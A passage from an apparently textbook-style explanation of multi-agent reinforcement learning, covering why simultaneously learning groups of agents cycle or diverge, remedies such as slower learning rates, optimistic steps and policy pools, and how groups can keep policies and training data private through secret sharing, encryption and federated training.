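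Policy gradient methods, which use only fresh samples, mostly avoid this problem, but their critics still lag. If each update closes 10% of the gap between a critic's prediction and the true value, the critic still predicts 0.54 ten updates after the drop from 0.8 to 0.4. An error that is the same for every action cancels out of the policy gradient on average, so it mainly adds noise. Critic errors do more damage when they differ between actions, or when the program uses the critic's predictions in place of later rewards.

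Even with fresh samples and a perfect critic, the carts' gradient is correct only for the drones' current policy, and by the time the carts have updated their policy, the drones have updated theirs too.

### Change inside the group

Cart 3 also shares the building with eleven other carts, whose policies change at every update. The carts' trainer has the old and new parameters for these policies, which it doesn't have for the drones, so it can calculate how much the carts' behaviour has changed and limit the size of the step.

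However, because the carts share each update, they all change in the same direction at once. Suppose twelve carts choose between two aisles, and each loses 1 for every other cart in its aisle. They share a policy that picks the first aisle with probability $\tfrac12 + x$. For a single cart, the gradient with respect to its own probability is $-22x$, so an update with step size $h$ gives

$$x \leftarrow (1 - 22h)\,x$$

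At $h = 0.05$, the new $x$ is −0.1 times the old one, and the carts are almost evenly spread after a couple of updates. At $h = 0.1$, it is −1.2 times the old one. All twelve carts move towards the emptier aisle at once, and the swings grow until the whole fleet is switching back and forth. A smaller step solves this problem, but it may not be enough when groups have opposing goals.

### Matching pennies

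In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't, and the second gets the opposite. Suppose each player is a group whose network outputs one probability of heads, $\tfrac12 + x$ for the first group and $\tfrac12 + y$ for the second. The choices match with probability $\tfrac12 + 2xy$, so the first group's expected payoff is $4xy$ and the second's is $-4xy$. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$.

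The first group's gradient is $4y$ and the second's is $-4x$. If both take a step of size $h$ at the same time,

$$x' = x + 4hy, \qquad y' = y - 4hx$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + 16h^2)\,(x^2 + y^2)$$

At $h = 0.05$, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.04 each step. Starting from (0.1, 0), play moves to (0.1, −0.02), then (0.096, −0.04), and continues around the equilibrium. A full circle takes about 32 steps and increases the distance by about 87%. The probabilities can't go past 0 or 1, so once they reach those limits, play circles near them.

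Reducing the step size to 0.005 cuts the growth to about 6% per circle, but each circle takes ten times as many steps. No positive step size makes the spiral turn inward. The gradients here are exact, so noise, old samples or a poor critic did not cause the failure.

The average of the policies during training stays near one half, which would be a usable solution in this game. But Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that averaging depends on a convexity property that games with several states lack.

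### What researchers have proved

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that independent policy gradients can work in two-player zero-sum games if one player learns much more slowly than the other. Their theorem assumes that:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and both players observe the full state;
- each player stores its policy as a table and sometimes acts at random;
- the game has some chance of ending at every step;
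- the starting distribution gives the players enough access to the states that matter.

To reach an error of $\epsilon$, the slower learning rate in the theorem is proportional to $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the faster one to $\epsilon^6$. For an error of 0.1, the two rates differ by a factor of more than 30,000, ignoring constants. The players must agree in advance which of them will use the slower rate.

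The guarantee covers only the slower player. A policy picked at random from those the slower player used during training is nearly optimal on average, even against the worst possible opponent, but its last policy may not be. The faster player approximates a best response and may be easy to exploit. The designer can get a good policy for both players by running the training again with the roles reversed.

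Matching pennies shows why this works. If the first group's step size is 0.0005 and the second's is 0.05, the second group soon swings between always playing heads and always playing tails. The first group changes too slowly to follow, and its probability of playing heads stays within about 0.05 of one half. An opponent could win at most about 0.1 per game from the first group, but up to 1 from the second when it is at an extreme.

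Ding and colleagues cover a more cooperative class called Markov potential games. In these games there is a single function $\Phi$ that changes by exactly as much as a player's own return whenever that player alone changes policy:

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other players' policies. If all players have the same reward, their common return serves as $\Phi$. The two-aisle game also has such a $\Phi$, equal to minus the number of pairs of carts in the same aisle.

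In such a game, each player's improvement raises the same function. Simultaneous updates can interfere with each other, but this interference shrinks faster than the improvements as the steps get smaller. Ding and colleagues show that, with exact averaged returns, the number of iterations needed to come within $\epsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. When players estimate their returns from samples with a linear model, the number of samples needed grows as $1/\epsilon^5$. These results guarantee that at least one policy reached during training is close to an equilibrium, though it may not be the best equilibrium.

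The steps must be small. For teams with a common reward, Ding and colleagues use a step size of $(1-\gamma)/(2NA)$, where $N$ is the number of players and $A$ the number of actions. For fifteen players with six actions each and a discount factor of 0.99, that is about 0.00006. With rewards between 0 and 1, an action's probability can then change by at most about half a percentage point per iteration.

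Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, extend these results to environments that react to the policies in use, such as customers who change their orders in response to how the carts operate. Their players approach a stable point where none of them would gain by switching policies if the environment stayed as it was. There is an extra error term that depends on how strongly the environment reacts. A stable point is also an approximate Nash equilibrium, to within

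$$\delta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\omega_r + \frac{\gamma\,\omega_p\sqrt{S}}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $\omega_r$ and $\omega_p$ measure how sensitive rewards and transitions are to the policies. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 states, sensitivities of only 0.001 give a $\delta$ of about 99. The largest possible return is 100, so the bound then says almost nothing. The theory is most informative when the reaction affects rewards alone. If $\omega_p$ is zero, the same sensitivity gives a $\delta$ of 0.1.

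There is no general guarantee of convergence for games that are neither zero-sum nor potential games. Daskalakis and colleagues note that earlier work found games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in which independent policy gradients fail to converge even when they start near an equilibrium. Ding and colleagues' basic method can also diverge in zero-sum games such as matching pennies.

An "optimistic" variant provably converges in both two-player zero-sum games and two-player games with a common reward, without the players knowing which kind they are in. Each player takes its usual step, then an extra provisional step in the same direction before acting. In matching pennies at $h = 0.05$, the squared distance soon shrinks by about 4% per step. The general guarantee is much weaker. The bound on the average error falls as $T^{-1/6}$, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many iterations.

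### From players to groups

These theorems cover individual players that each have a table of action probabilities, not groups of carts that share a neural network. Twelve carts that act independently with one policy can't produce every distribution over joint actions, as in Kuba and colleagues' game of zeros and ones. The property that Daskalakis and colleagues use to rule out poor local optima may fail under that restriction, so their theorem applies directly to two groups only if each group has a single member.

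A common reward makes the problem easier. If carts and drones maximise the same expected return $J(\theta_C, \theta_D)$, the carts follow its gradient with respect to $\theta_C$ and the drones follow its gradient with respect to $\theta_D$. Together, these steps are ordinary gradient ascent on $J$, so with exact gradients and small enough steps, the groups can't spiral, even if they share no parameters. They may still stop at a poor solution, as a single neural network can.

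When rewards differ, the mixed second derivatives show whether the groups could be playing a potential game. A potential function exists only if

$$\frac{\partial^2 J_C}{\partial \theta_C\,\partial \theta_D} = \frac{\partial^2 J_D}{\partial \theta_C\,\partial \theta_D}$$

where $J_C$ and $J_D$ are the returns of the two groups. In matching pennies the two sides are 4 and −4. In a warehouse where drones block carts but carts never affect drones, the right-hand side is 0 and the left-hand side usually isn't, so there is no potential function. But this case is harmless, because the drones' learning problem doesn't depend on the carts. Once the drones settle, the carts' environment stops changing. Cycles need influence in both directions.

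Individual rewards within a group cause another problem. If each cart earns reward only for its own deliveries, the pooled update credits a cart's action with that cart's return and ignores the action's effect on the other carts' returns. The update therefore isn't the gradient of the group's total return, so the group doesn't behave like one player in either theorem.

*Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and colleagues, 2023) proves that many identical agents, each learning only from its own experience, can approach an equilibrium up to an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of agents. Each agent has so little influence that the population changes smoothly. Ignoring constants, the error is 0.01 for 10,000 agents but 0.29 for twelve. The theorem also requires a stable population and a reward bonus that keeps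 policies from becoming too predictable. It covers only one population, so it doesn't apply when a second group is learning at the same time.

### Does sharing more solve the problem?

An early version of the paper on padding, *Parameter Sharing is Surprisingly Useful for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Hari and colleagues, 2020), argues that more centralised learning makes this problem arbitrarily small. It describes two learners, Alice and Bob. Alice learns Bob's behaviour and adapts to it. Bob then adapts to Alice, so part of what she learned is wrong and she has to relearn it. Terry and colleagues call this "ringing".

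Their model, called MAILP, gives each agent an amount of information between 0 and 1. A fixed share of it, $C$, has to be about each other agent. If an agent currently has information $I$ about another, then at each step it gains up to

$$K\,(C - I)$$

where $K$ measures how centralised the learning is. It also loses some of what it knew, and the loss is larger when the other agent has just learned more. Terry and colleagues derive a minimum number of steps for learning to finish, and this minimum falls as $K$ rises. They assign full parameter sharing the highest value, $K = 1$, because agents with the same network always have up-to-date information about each other.

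That last step is an assumption about what sharing does. Sharing parameters with eleven other carts doesn't give a cart information about what they will observe or how it should respond. The carts in the two-aisle example share every parameter and can still overshoot, because the program computes each update against the carts' previous policy.

The bounds are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a lower minimum doesn't prove that learning is faster. The actual time may be far above the minimum. Terry and colleagues plot the case of three agents that each start with 0.01 units of information about each other, where 90% of what an agent must know concerns the other two. At $K = 1$, the minimum is about 1.5 steps. But under the model's equations, learning takes 28 steps even at the fastest rate they allow, compared with one step for a single agent. The ringing therefore remains in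 the model even with full sharing.

In experiments with eleven learning algorithms on the three tasks from Gupta and colleagues, shared networks always did better than independent ones. But each task had only one type of agent. The shared network also trained on more experience, eight times as much in the pursuit task, so its advantage could come from the extra experience, a more stable environment, or both.

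### Remedies for the spiral

Matching pennies is a useful first test of a remedy because the right answer is known. Every group in the table uses a step size of 0.05 except the slower group in the second row.

| Method | Result in matching pennies | What the groups must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, simultaneous steps | Squared distance grows 4% per step | Nothing |
| Learning rates 100 times apart | Slower group stays within about 0.05 of one half | Which group is slower |
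| Optimistic steps | Squared distance soon shrinks about 4% per step | Only that they use this method |
| Taking turns | Play circles without growing or shrinking | Whose turn it is |
| Pool of past policies | Both groups reach one half after two rounds | Past policies to play against, and the results |
| Centralised critic | Squared distance grows 4% per step | Observations, and usually actions |

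When the groups take turns, the second computes its step after the first has moved. The quantity $x^2 + y^2 + 4hxy$ then stays exactly constant, so play follows a closed loop. Taking turns works better in a team with a common reward, because each small exact step raises the team's return before the next group moves. Kuba and colleagues build their algorithm on such sequential updates. The second group can collect new samples with the first group's new policy, but two groups then need about twice as many episodes per round. Alternatively, the first group can share how the probabilities of its recorded actions have changed, so that the second can reweight the samples it already has.

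### Staged training in a simulated economy

Groups can also start learning at different times. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates an economy with 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government. Each type has one policy network, which also receives details such as a firm's identity or how much a consumer dislikes work.

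If all types learn from the start, a few badly chosen prices or taxes can stop the economy. Firms that explore very high prices drive consumption to zero. They then sell nothing at any price they try, and production ceases. Curry and colleagues therefore train the types in stages:

1. Consumers learn while prices, wages and taxes stay fixed.
2. The program gradually widens the range of prices and wages that firms can choose. The firms' network is still random and doesn't train, so consumers practise against the full range without firms exploiting them.
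3. Firms start to learn, and consumers continue.
4. The program widens the range of taxes in the same way, after which the government starts to learn.

New learners also begin with a strong incentive to act unpredictably, which gives the others time to adapt. The government's learning rate is half that of the other types, a much smaller difference than the zero-sum theorem requires.

To test whether the policies were at an equilibrium, Curry and colleagues trained each type further while holding the others fixed. At an equilibrium, no type would gain from this. Consumers gained less than 3% of the improvement they had made during the original training, firms less than 10% and the government less than 1%. These were the worst cases among ten runs, and most gains were much smaller. The test changes the policy of a whole type, so it can't show whether a single firm would gain by acting alone.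 The extra training may also have missed better policies.

Curry and colleagues report that training collapsed "much more often" without staging but give no figures, so it isn't clear how much staging helped. Even with staging, most runs ended with little work or production when firms could sell only to consumers. The better results came from economies with an export market, which kept demand from disappearing when prices were too high.

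Staging requires a common schedule and some control over the actions each group can take, but the groups don't have to reveal any parameters. The order may favour one outcome over another, because later groups start learning against opponents that have already learned patterns of behaviour.

### Training against past policies

Another approach trains one group at a time while the others stay fixed. The learning group's environment is then stationary, so any single-agent method applies. But if each group always trains against its opponent's latest policy, this approach still fails in matching pennies. The first group learns to play heads against heads, the second switches to tails, the first switches to tails too, and the cycle continues.

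Policy space response oracles (PSRO) avoid this by keeping a pool of old policies for each player. In each round, every player trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the others' pools. The program simulates the new combinations, records the payoffs, and computes a Nash equilibrium of the game they define, which determines how often to draw each policy in the next round. In matching pennies, both pools soon contain "heads" and "tails", and each player chooses them equally often at equilibrium.

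*Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2024) compares PSRO with independent training in an economy with two households, two firms, a central bank and a government. Each of the four agent types has one network. After 800 episodes, PSRO reached rewards similar to those of independent training after 4,000.

The saving is smaller than it sounds because PSRO trains each type separately and also has to simulate combinations of their policies. Training each of four types for 800 episodes takes 3,200 episodes in total. After eight rounds, each type has up to nine policies, which gives up to 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations. Dwarakanath and colleagues simulate each combination ten times, which adds about 65,600 runs. A fifth type would multiply the number of runs by nine.

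They also measured regret, which is how much each type could gain by switching to a policy from the other method. Total regret was lower for PSRO but small for both methods. The government's regret under independent training, for example, was 0.06% of its return. The test included only policies the two methods had found, so it doesn't show that either result was close to a true equilibrium. Independent learning may simply have worked well enough in this economy.

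*Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz, 2026) uses a simpler version of the idea. Delivery vans share a policy that decides when, where and how much to charge, and they queue if too many choose the same station. In each training episode, one van learns while the others run a frozen policy drawn from a pool of earlier versions. Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz also tried independent learning and a centralised critic, but neither worked as well, though they give no figures.

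The final policy completed 98.6% of shifts on time across twenty simulated cities, compared with 99.5% for a planner that knew each shift's future. This result can't be attributed entirely to stopping the other vans from learning, because freezing them also made it easier to tell which van's actions had earned the reward. Training also needed a good starting policy, which was copied from a simple charging rule. An evolutionary method that used none of these techniques still completed 96.8%.

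This study deals with change inside one group, since all the vans share a policy. Freezing the other vans also gives up most of the data advantage of sharing, because only one van in a fleet of 45 then provides experience to train the network in each episode. Freezing another group gives up much less of it, since all twelve carts could learn together while the drones run an old policy. The drones' operator could run that policy on its own computers without handing over the parameters.

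### What a centralised critic can fix

A centralised critic can account for the other group's actions when it predicts returns. In the aisle example, it could learn one value for entering when the drone is low and another for entering when the drone is high. If the drones start flying low more often, the immediate reward for each combination stays the same, so the critic has less to relearn. Its predictions of later rewards still depend on what the drones will do next.

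The carts' policy also has to perform well against the drones' current behaviour, and a better critic doesn't stop that behaviour from changing. This is why a centralised critic makes no difference in matching pennies, where the gradients are already exact.

Lee, Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, found mixed results for independent learning. In a game where three predators chase a faster prey, independent learners performed well individually but failed to cooperate with allies or compete against enemies. In a task where two agents had to tell each other where to go, most independent methods did worse than methods with centralised training, but one with a memory did about as well. In the video game Pong, where both players see everything, the independent method DQN beat MAPPO and MADDPG, which use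 centralised critics.

These methods differ in more than their critics, and Lee and colleagues did not tune the default settings. But the results suggest that a centralised critic helps most when it supplies information that the agents lack. If carts and drones already observe what matters about each other, a critic that spans both groups may add little.

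## What keeping a group's policy private protects and what it costs

Some remedies for non-stationarity, such as handing over past policies, depend on the groups' owners trusting each other. But the carts and the drones may belong to rival companies. A trained policy can be expensive to produce, and a rival could copy it or search it for weaknesses. Independent training lets each company keep its policy network private, although this hides less than it seems to.

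### Parameters, data and behaviour

A group might want to hide three different things:

- its parameters, such as the 18,000 numbers in the carts' network;
- its data, meaning the observations, actions and rewards from training, which could reveal a company's orders or customers;
- its behaviour, meaning what its agents do in each situation.

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Jia (2021) protect only the parameters, so no agent may use another's policy. The agents cooperate and can all see the full state, every action and the common reward. In the simpler of the two methods, the agents exchange no messages. Each keeps a table of long-run values for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Li and Jia prove that the team's return never falls if the agents take turns updating and their value estimates are exact, although the final policies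 may not be the best possible.

On random problems with 100 states and three actions per agent, four agents using this method learned faster than a centralised actor-critic method but finished with a lower return. Five agents learned faster and finished with a higher return, probably because the centralised method then had to choose among 243 joint actions instead of 81. Keeping parameters private can therefore do little or no harm to performance, at least when the agents can see everything else.

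If the carts and drones belong to different companies, what each company gives up depends on how they train:

| Arrangement | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | Both companies have the whole network | All samples go to a common trainer |
| Centralised critic | Each company keeps its own | Observations, and usually actions and rewards, go to the critic |
| Exchanged gradients for a common network | Both companies have the whole network | Samples stay at home, but gradients carry information about them |
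| Independent training | Each company keeps its own | Each company keeps its own |

None of these arrangements hides a group's behaviour, because the drones fly in the same building as the carts and have to respond to what the carts do.

### How much hidden parameters are worth

Access to a policy's internals can give an opponent a large advantage. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained opponents against 20 fixed policies in a simulated football game. Some opponents observed only the game, while others also received information from inside the target's network. The best-informed opponents did as well after 5 million training steps as the uninformed ones did after 50 million, and performed better at the end of training.

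The advantage was smaller against a small language model, where informed attackers learned faster but ended up about level with uninformed ones. The football policies also stayed fixed, whereas a leaked copy of a cart policy becomes less accurate as the company keeps training its carts. Casper and colleagues see their method mainly as a tool for developers, who normally have access to internals that outsiders lack. A company that keeps its parameters private can therefore look for weaknesses faster than its rivals can.

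But a rival may be able to copy a policy without its parameters. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) show in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* that an observer can closely approximate a hidden policy by watching which actions the policy takes in which situations. Their copies matched the originals' behaviour with a fidelity of up to 97%. The researchers didn't try to recover the exact parameters, since different parameters can produce the same behaviour.

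This makes Li and Jia's kind of privacy look weak, because their agents can all see the states and actions that such a copy requires. Hiding observations offers more protection, since a drone may see a cart turn left without detecting what the cart is carrying or which order it is filling. Chen and colleagues also assume that the observer can run the target system, which a rival company usually can't do with someone else's carts.

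Sharing a network within a group makes its behaviour easier to copy. Suppose that carts turn left at a junction with probability 0.7, and that an observer wants to estimate this from $n$ turns. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

which is about 0.05 after 100 turns. If each cart passes the junction once per episode, twelve carts with a common policy provide 100 turns in about nine episodes. A cart with its own policy would take 100. Hidden parameters slow a rival down, but the delay is shorter when many agents run the same policy in public.

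### Adding up values in secret

The companies may also want to coordinate better than independent training allows without revealing their data. Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2023), in *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt a method called VDN, which estimates a team's value by adding up one value per agent. VDN normally collects all the agents' data on a central computer, but its training formula doesn't require that. For each recorded step, the team's prediction error is

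$$\Delta = r + \sum_i m_i, \qquad m_i = \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(\tau_i', a') - Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$$

where $r$ is the common reward, $Q_i$ is agent $i$'s value estimate, $\tau_i$ is its history of observations and actions, and $\tau_i'$ is that history one step later. Each agent can compute $m_i$ from its own data. Once it knows $\Delta$, it can also update its own network. All it needs from the others is the total of their $m_i$.

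The agents find this total by secret sharing. Each one splits its number into random pieces, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. Every agent then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum. In this example, three agents have the numbers 4, 7 and 2, and all sums wrap around at 100:

| | Piece for agent 1 | Piece for agent 2 | Piece for agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 splits 4 | 61 | 25 | 18 |
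| Agent 2 splits 7 | 33 | 90 | 84 |
| Agent 3 splits 2 | 12 | 45 | 45 |
| Announced sum | 6 | 60 | 47 |

The announced sums add up to 113, which wraps around to 13, the correct total. Someone who has only some of a number's pieces can't learn anything about the number from them.

The total can still reveal what a company contributed. If there are only two companies and one contributes 4 to a total of 13, it knows the other contributed 9. Secret sharing therefore can't hide the carts' number from the drones' owner when they are the only two groups. With three companies, each learns only the sum of the other two's numbers, unless two of them pool their numbers to work out the third's.

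An agent's actions might also reveal something about its training data. To limit this, Gohari and colleagues cap the size of each sample's gradient and add random noise to the updates. This provides differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one record in the training data has only a limited effect on the outcome. At the level they report, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^{2.90} \approx 18$ times its original value, plus 0.00049, so a probability of 1% could rise to about 18%. The guarantee protects single records better than habits. If the carts use the east loading dock every day, that habit appears in thousands of records, and limiting the effect of any one of them does little to hide it.

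Gohari and colleagues tested the method on a StarCraft map where three agents fight three enemies. Secret sharing alone barely reduced performance, and the team still did better than independent learners. With the noise, the agents reached 80% of the ordinary method's win rate. Training also became less stable, so the program saved versions that performed well and kept later training close to them. The test used only one small map, so we can't tell from it how the loss would change with fifteen machines.

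### Sending one number per agent

*PP-MARL* (Yuan, Chung and Fu, 2022) keeps a central computer but sends it much less data. Each agent has a local critic that turns its observation and action into a single number. A global critic on the central computer combines these numbers into an estimate of the team's return. Observations, actions and rewards stay with the agents, and the central computer sends them only its choice of which stored records to use.

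Even these numbers leak information, so Yuan and colleagues also tried to hide them. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers that it can't read. It supports only addition and multiplication, but neural networks usually need other operations too. In the interactive version, the agents or a trusted device decrypt the intermediate results, carry out those operations and encrypt the results again. A less demanding version simplifies the critic to avoid this step. Another option is to add noise.

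In the main test by Yuan and colleagues, three drones try to cover three target areas. The researchers measured privacy by trying to reconstruct the hidden data from what each method reveals. A larger reconstruction error means better protection, and the error is 0.23 when the agents reveal nothing.

| Method | What the agents reveal | Targets covered per episode | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
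| Independent training | Nothing | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| Centralised critic (MADDPG) | Observations, actions, rewards | 6.9 | 0 |
| Federated method (FedQ) | Rewards, local values, network weights | 7.0 | 0.056 |
| PP-MARL | Local values | 9.4 | 0.064 |
| PP-MARL, interactive encryption | Encrypted values | 9.4 | 0.23 |
| PP-MARL, cheaper encryption | Encrypted values | 8.8 | 0.23 |
| PP-MARL, noise | Noisy values | 8.3 | 0.20 |

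The less resource-intensive encryption lowered performance by 6% and the added noise lowered it by 12%, but both versions still did far better than independent training. Interactive encryption kept the full performance, but training with it used about 34 times the bandwidth and 20 times the energy of plain PP-MARL.

Without encryption or noise, PP-MARL protected the data only slightly better than FedQ, which also reveals network weights. The measured reconstruction error doesn't guarantee privacy, since a better reconstruction method might recover more. Agents also send the central computer a training loss that depends on their rewards, so the rewards aren't completely hidden. The comparison doesn't include the spread between runs, and PP-MARL's lead over a better-informed critic may partly reflect how well each method suited this task.

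### Exchanging likelihood ratios

In *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* by Li and He (2020), agents exchange only how much more or less likely an action has become. Each agent estimates the action probabilities of all the agents from its own observation, but uses only its own part when it acts. At each update, the agents together maximise

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi^i(a \mid o^i)}{\pi^i_{\text{old}}(a \mid o^i)}\; A^i(o^i, a)\right]$$

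where $a$ is the joint action, $o^i$ is agent $i$'s observation, and $A^i$ is its advantage, computed from its own rewards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. For every recorded action, neighbouring agents have to agree on this ratio, and a cap limits how far the policies can move.

Suppose only carts earn rewards. A drone climbs out of an aisle, and a cart gets through and makes a delivery. The drone earns nothing for climbing, but the cart's advantage favours a higher ratio for that action. The agreement passes this preference to the drone without revealing the cart's observation or reward, although the cart needs access to the drone's action.

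Li and He tested the method on tasks where only some agents earned rewards. In one, hunters collected treasure, but only the banks that received it were rewarded, and the hunters were penalised for collisions. Hunters that trained independently learned to stay away from each other, and some left the area. Teams that exchanged ratios did practically as well as teams with a centralised policy, except on a navigation task with three agents, where they did somewhat worse than a nearly optimal centralised policy.

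Li and He argue that the ratios contain no private information, but they don't prove it, and the claim is too strong. In the earlier example where the drones began to fly low more often, the ratios were 3 for flying low and 0.5 for the only alternative, flying high. Anyone who knows that both ratios belong to the same situation can solve

$$3p + 0.5\,(1 - p) = 1$$

because the new probabilities must add up to 1. The answer is $p = 0.2$, the drones' old probability of flying low. With more actions, two ratios aren't enough, and it is harder to match ratios to situations when agents hide their observations. But the agents exchange a great many ratios. With twelve agents, each policy update in Li and He's experiments involved 500 exchanges about 10,000 recorded steps and twelve agents' actions, which makes about 60 million numbers in each direction.

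Li and Jia also use likelihood ratios in their second method, which reuses old samples. To correct for changes in the other agents' policies, each agent needs the product of their ratios. The agents repeatedly average the logarithms of their ratios with their neighbours until each can work out the total and subtract its own part. In a large network, this hides an agent's contribution from distant agents, but its neighbours receive its first message before any averaging.

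All these methods assume that the agents want the whole team to do well. That may be true of two hospitals or two departments with confidential data and a common goal. A company has no such reason to raise a competitor's rewards, and it could send false numbers to steer the competitor's training.

### Two firms with six carts each

Grouping by type assumes that all agents of one type can share a network. But suppose two firms each own six identical carts. Sharing one network among all twelve carts would be more efficient, but each firm needs its own network to keep its policy private.

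How many more episodes each firm needs after the split depends on how strongly the carts' returns are correlated. By the earlier formula for the value of pooled samples, twelve carts with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.75 independent ones, and six are equivalent to 3, so each firm would need about 25% more episodes to estimate an average return equally well. It would need twice as many if the returns were uncorrelated, but only 8% more if the correlation were 0.5. If rewards are sparse, each firm would also wait about twice as long for its first delivery by chance.

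Besides protecting privacy, separate networks let the firms' carts take different roles at a narrow aisle. But six of the twelve carts now change in ways that a firm's trainer can't calculate or limit.

Federated training is a middle course. Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A server sends the current network to both firms.
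2. Each firm trains it on its own samples.
3. Each firm sends back its new parameters or gradients.
4. The server averages them, usually giving more weight to a firm with more samples, and starts again.

If each firm collects 1,200 samples and computes one gradient per round, the average of their gradients is exactly the gradient of the pooled 2,400 samples. The firms then get the full benefit of one network without exchanging samples. If they train for many steps between rounds, averaging is no longer exactly equivalent to training on the pooled samples.

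But federated training of this kind doesn't keep the firms' policies private from each other, because both run the averaged network. Each can also work out the other's latest contribution. If one parameter is 0.3 in the first firm's version and 0.5 in an equally weighted average, it must be 0.7 in the second firm's version.

The updates can also reveal data. After the update in the first example, anyone with the old network and the step size could tell from the changed scores that the cart had driven forward and received a return of 2. Averaging over 1,200 samples hides single steps much better, and adding noise can hide them further but lowers performance somewhat.

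Cheruiyot and colleagues also mention that training stops if the server fails, and that averaging works less well when the participants' environments differ, because there may be no single policy that is best for all of them. Two firms with identical carts in one building largely avoid the second problem. If each firm earns rewards only for its own shelves, each cart should observe whether a shelf belongs to its own firm or the other firm, instead of the firm's name, so that one policy can suit both.

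The firms could also share only what they know about the building. In *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* by Wang, Yang and Su (2026), agent $k$ estimates the value of state $s$ as

$$V^k(s) = \phi(s)^\top B\, \omega^k$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a fixed list of features, $B$ is a matrix that picks out useful combinations of them, and $\omega^k$ weights those combinations for agent $k$. The server averages only $B$. Each agent keeps its own weights and its own policy.

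Wang and colleagues prove that the error bound falls as $1/\sqrt{TK}$ for $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, so it is 29% lower with two agents than with one. The proof assumes that the agents' values have this common structure and that each agent learns in its own environment, whereas the two firms' carts get in each other's way. In tests with a simulated hopping robot, agents whose actions worked differently did better when they shared early layers and kept separate final layers than when their networks were fully separate or fully averaged.

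For the two firms, the choices compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Samples per episode | Do raw samples leave the firm? | What the other firm receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, pooled data | 2,400 | Yes | The whole policy |
| One network, federated training | 2,400 | No | The whole policy |
| Common features, separate policies | 2,400 for the features, 1,200 for the rest | No | The common part |
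| Two networks | 1,200 | No | Nothing |

In a less demanding compromise, the firms train a basic cart policy together in a simulator that contains no secrets, and then each firm continues training alone. Teams of language models can already work this way by adding private adapters to a public model.

### No secrets within a group

Members of a group have no policy privacy from each other. All twelve carts in a group carry the same parameters, so anyone who extracts the network from one cart has the policy of all twelve, including each cart's individual behaviour if the network uses individual labels. This matters little when one company owns the group, but it does matter when the members belong to different people, such as the drivers in a ride-hailing service. Those drivers would need separate policies even if their cars were identical.

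In Li and Jia's definition, each agent has a private policy, so no two agents share one. The definition fits group sharing only if each "agent" in their model stands for a whole group with one owner.

### The case for visible policies

Secrecy also makes it harder for groups to cooperate. When the drones change their policy, the carts have to discover the change by trial and error. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that agents should be able to read each other's policies and adapt to them directly.

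Neural networks are poorly suited to this because a policy may have millions of parameters, and many different lists of parameters describe the same behaviour. For example, the 128 units in one layer of the carts' network can be reordered, along with their connections, in more than $10^{215}$ ways without changing the policy. Lin and colleagues therefore write policies as ordinary computer programs. A language model reads the partner's program, writes a program in response, and revises it using test results and error messages.

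A leaked network can still be harmful even though its parameters are hard to interpret. The opponents in Casper and colleagues' experiments didn't have to interpret them, because they received what the network computed in each situation. A cooperative partner could use a network in the same way, by running a copy and training against it.

Visible programs can also make cooperation stable where it otherwise wouldn't be. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Both cooperate and earn 1. A player that switches to any other program faces a defector and earns at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. It works only if each player runs the program it has shown, so a company that keeps training its policy would have to keep publishing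 it.

Lin and colleagues did not test cooperation between rivals. In three simple coordination games, where both agents always received the same payoff, the agents' programs quickly reached the best outcome. In a foraging game that required two agents to collect each item together, results varied widely and got worse late in training, so the method kept an earlier pair of programs. Lin and colleagues report no results for programs written without access to the partner's code, so it isn't clear how much that access helped.

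Groups can also get some of these benefits without publishing a whole policy. The carts' owner could promise that its carts will always give way to drones in narrow aisles, and build that rule into their control software. The drones could then train against a fixed rule, while the rest of the carts' policy stayed private.
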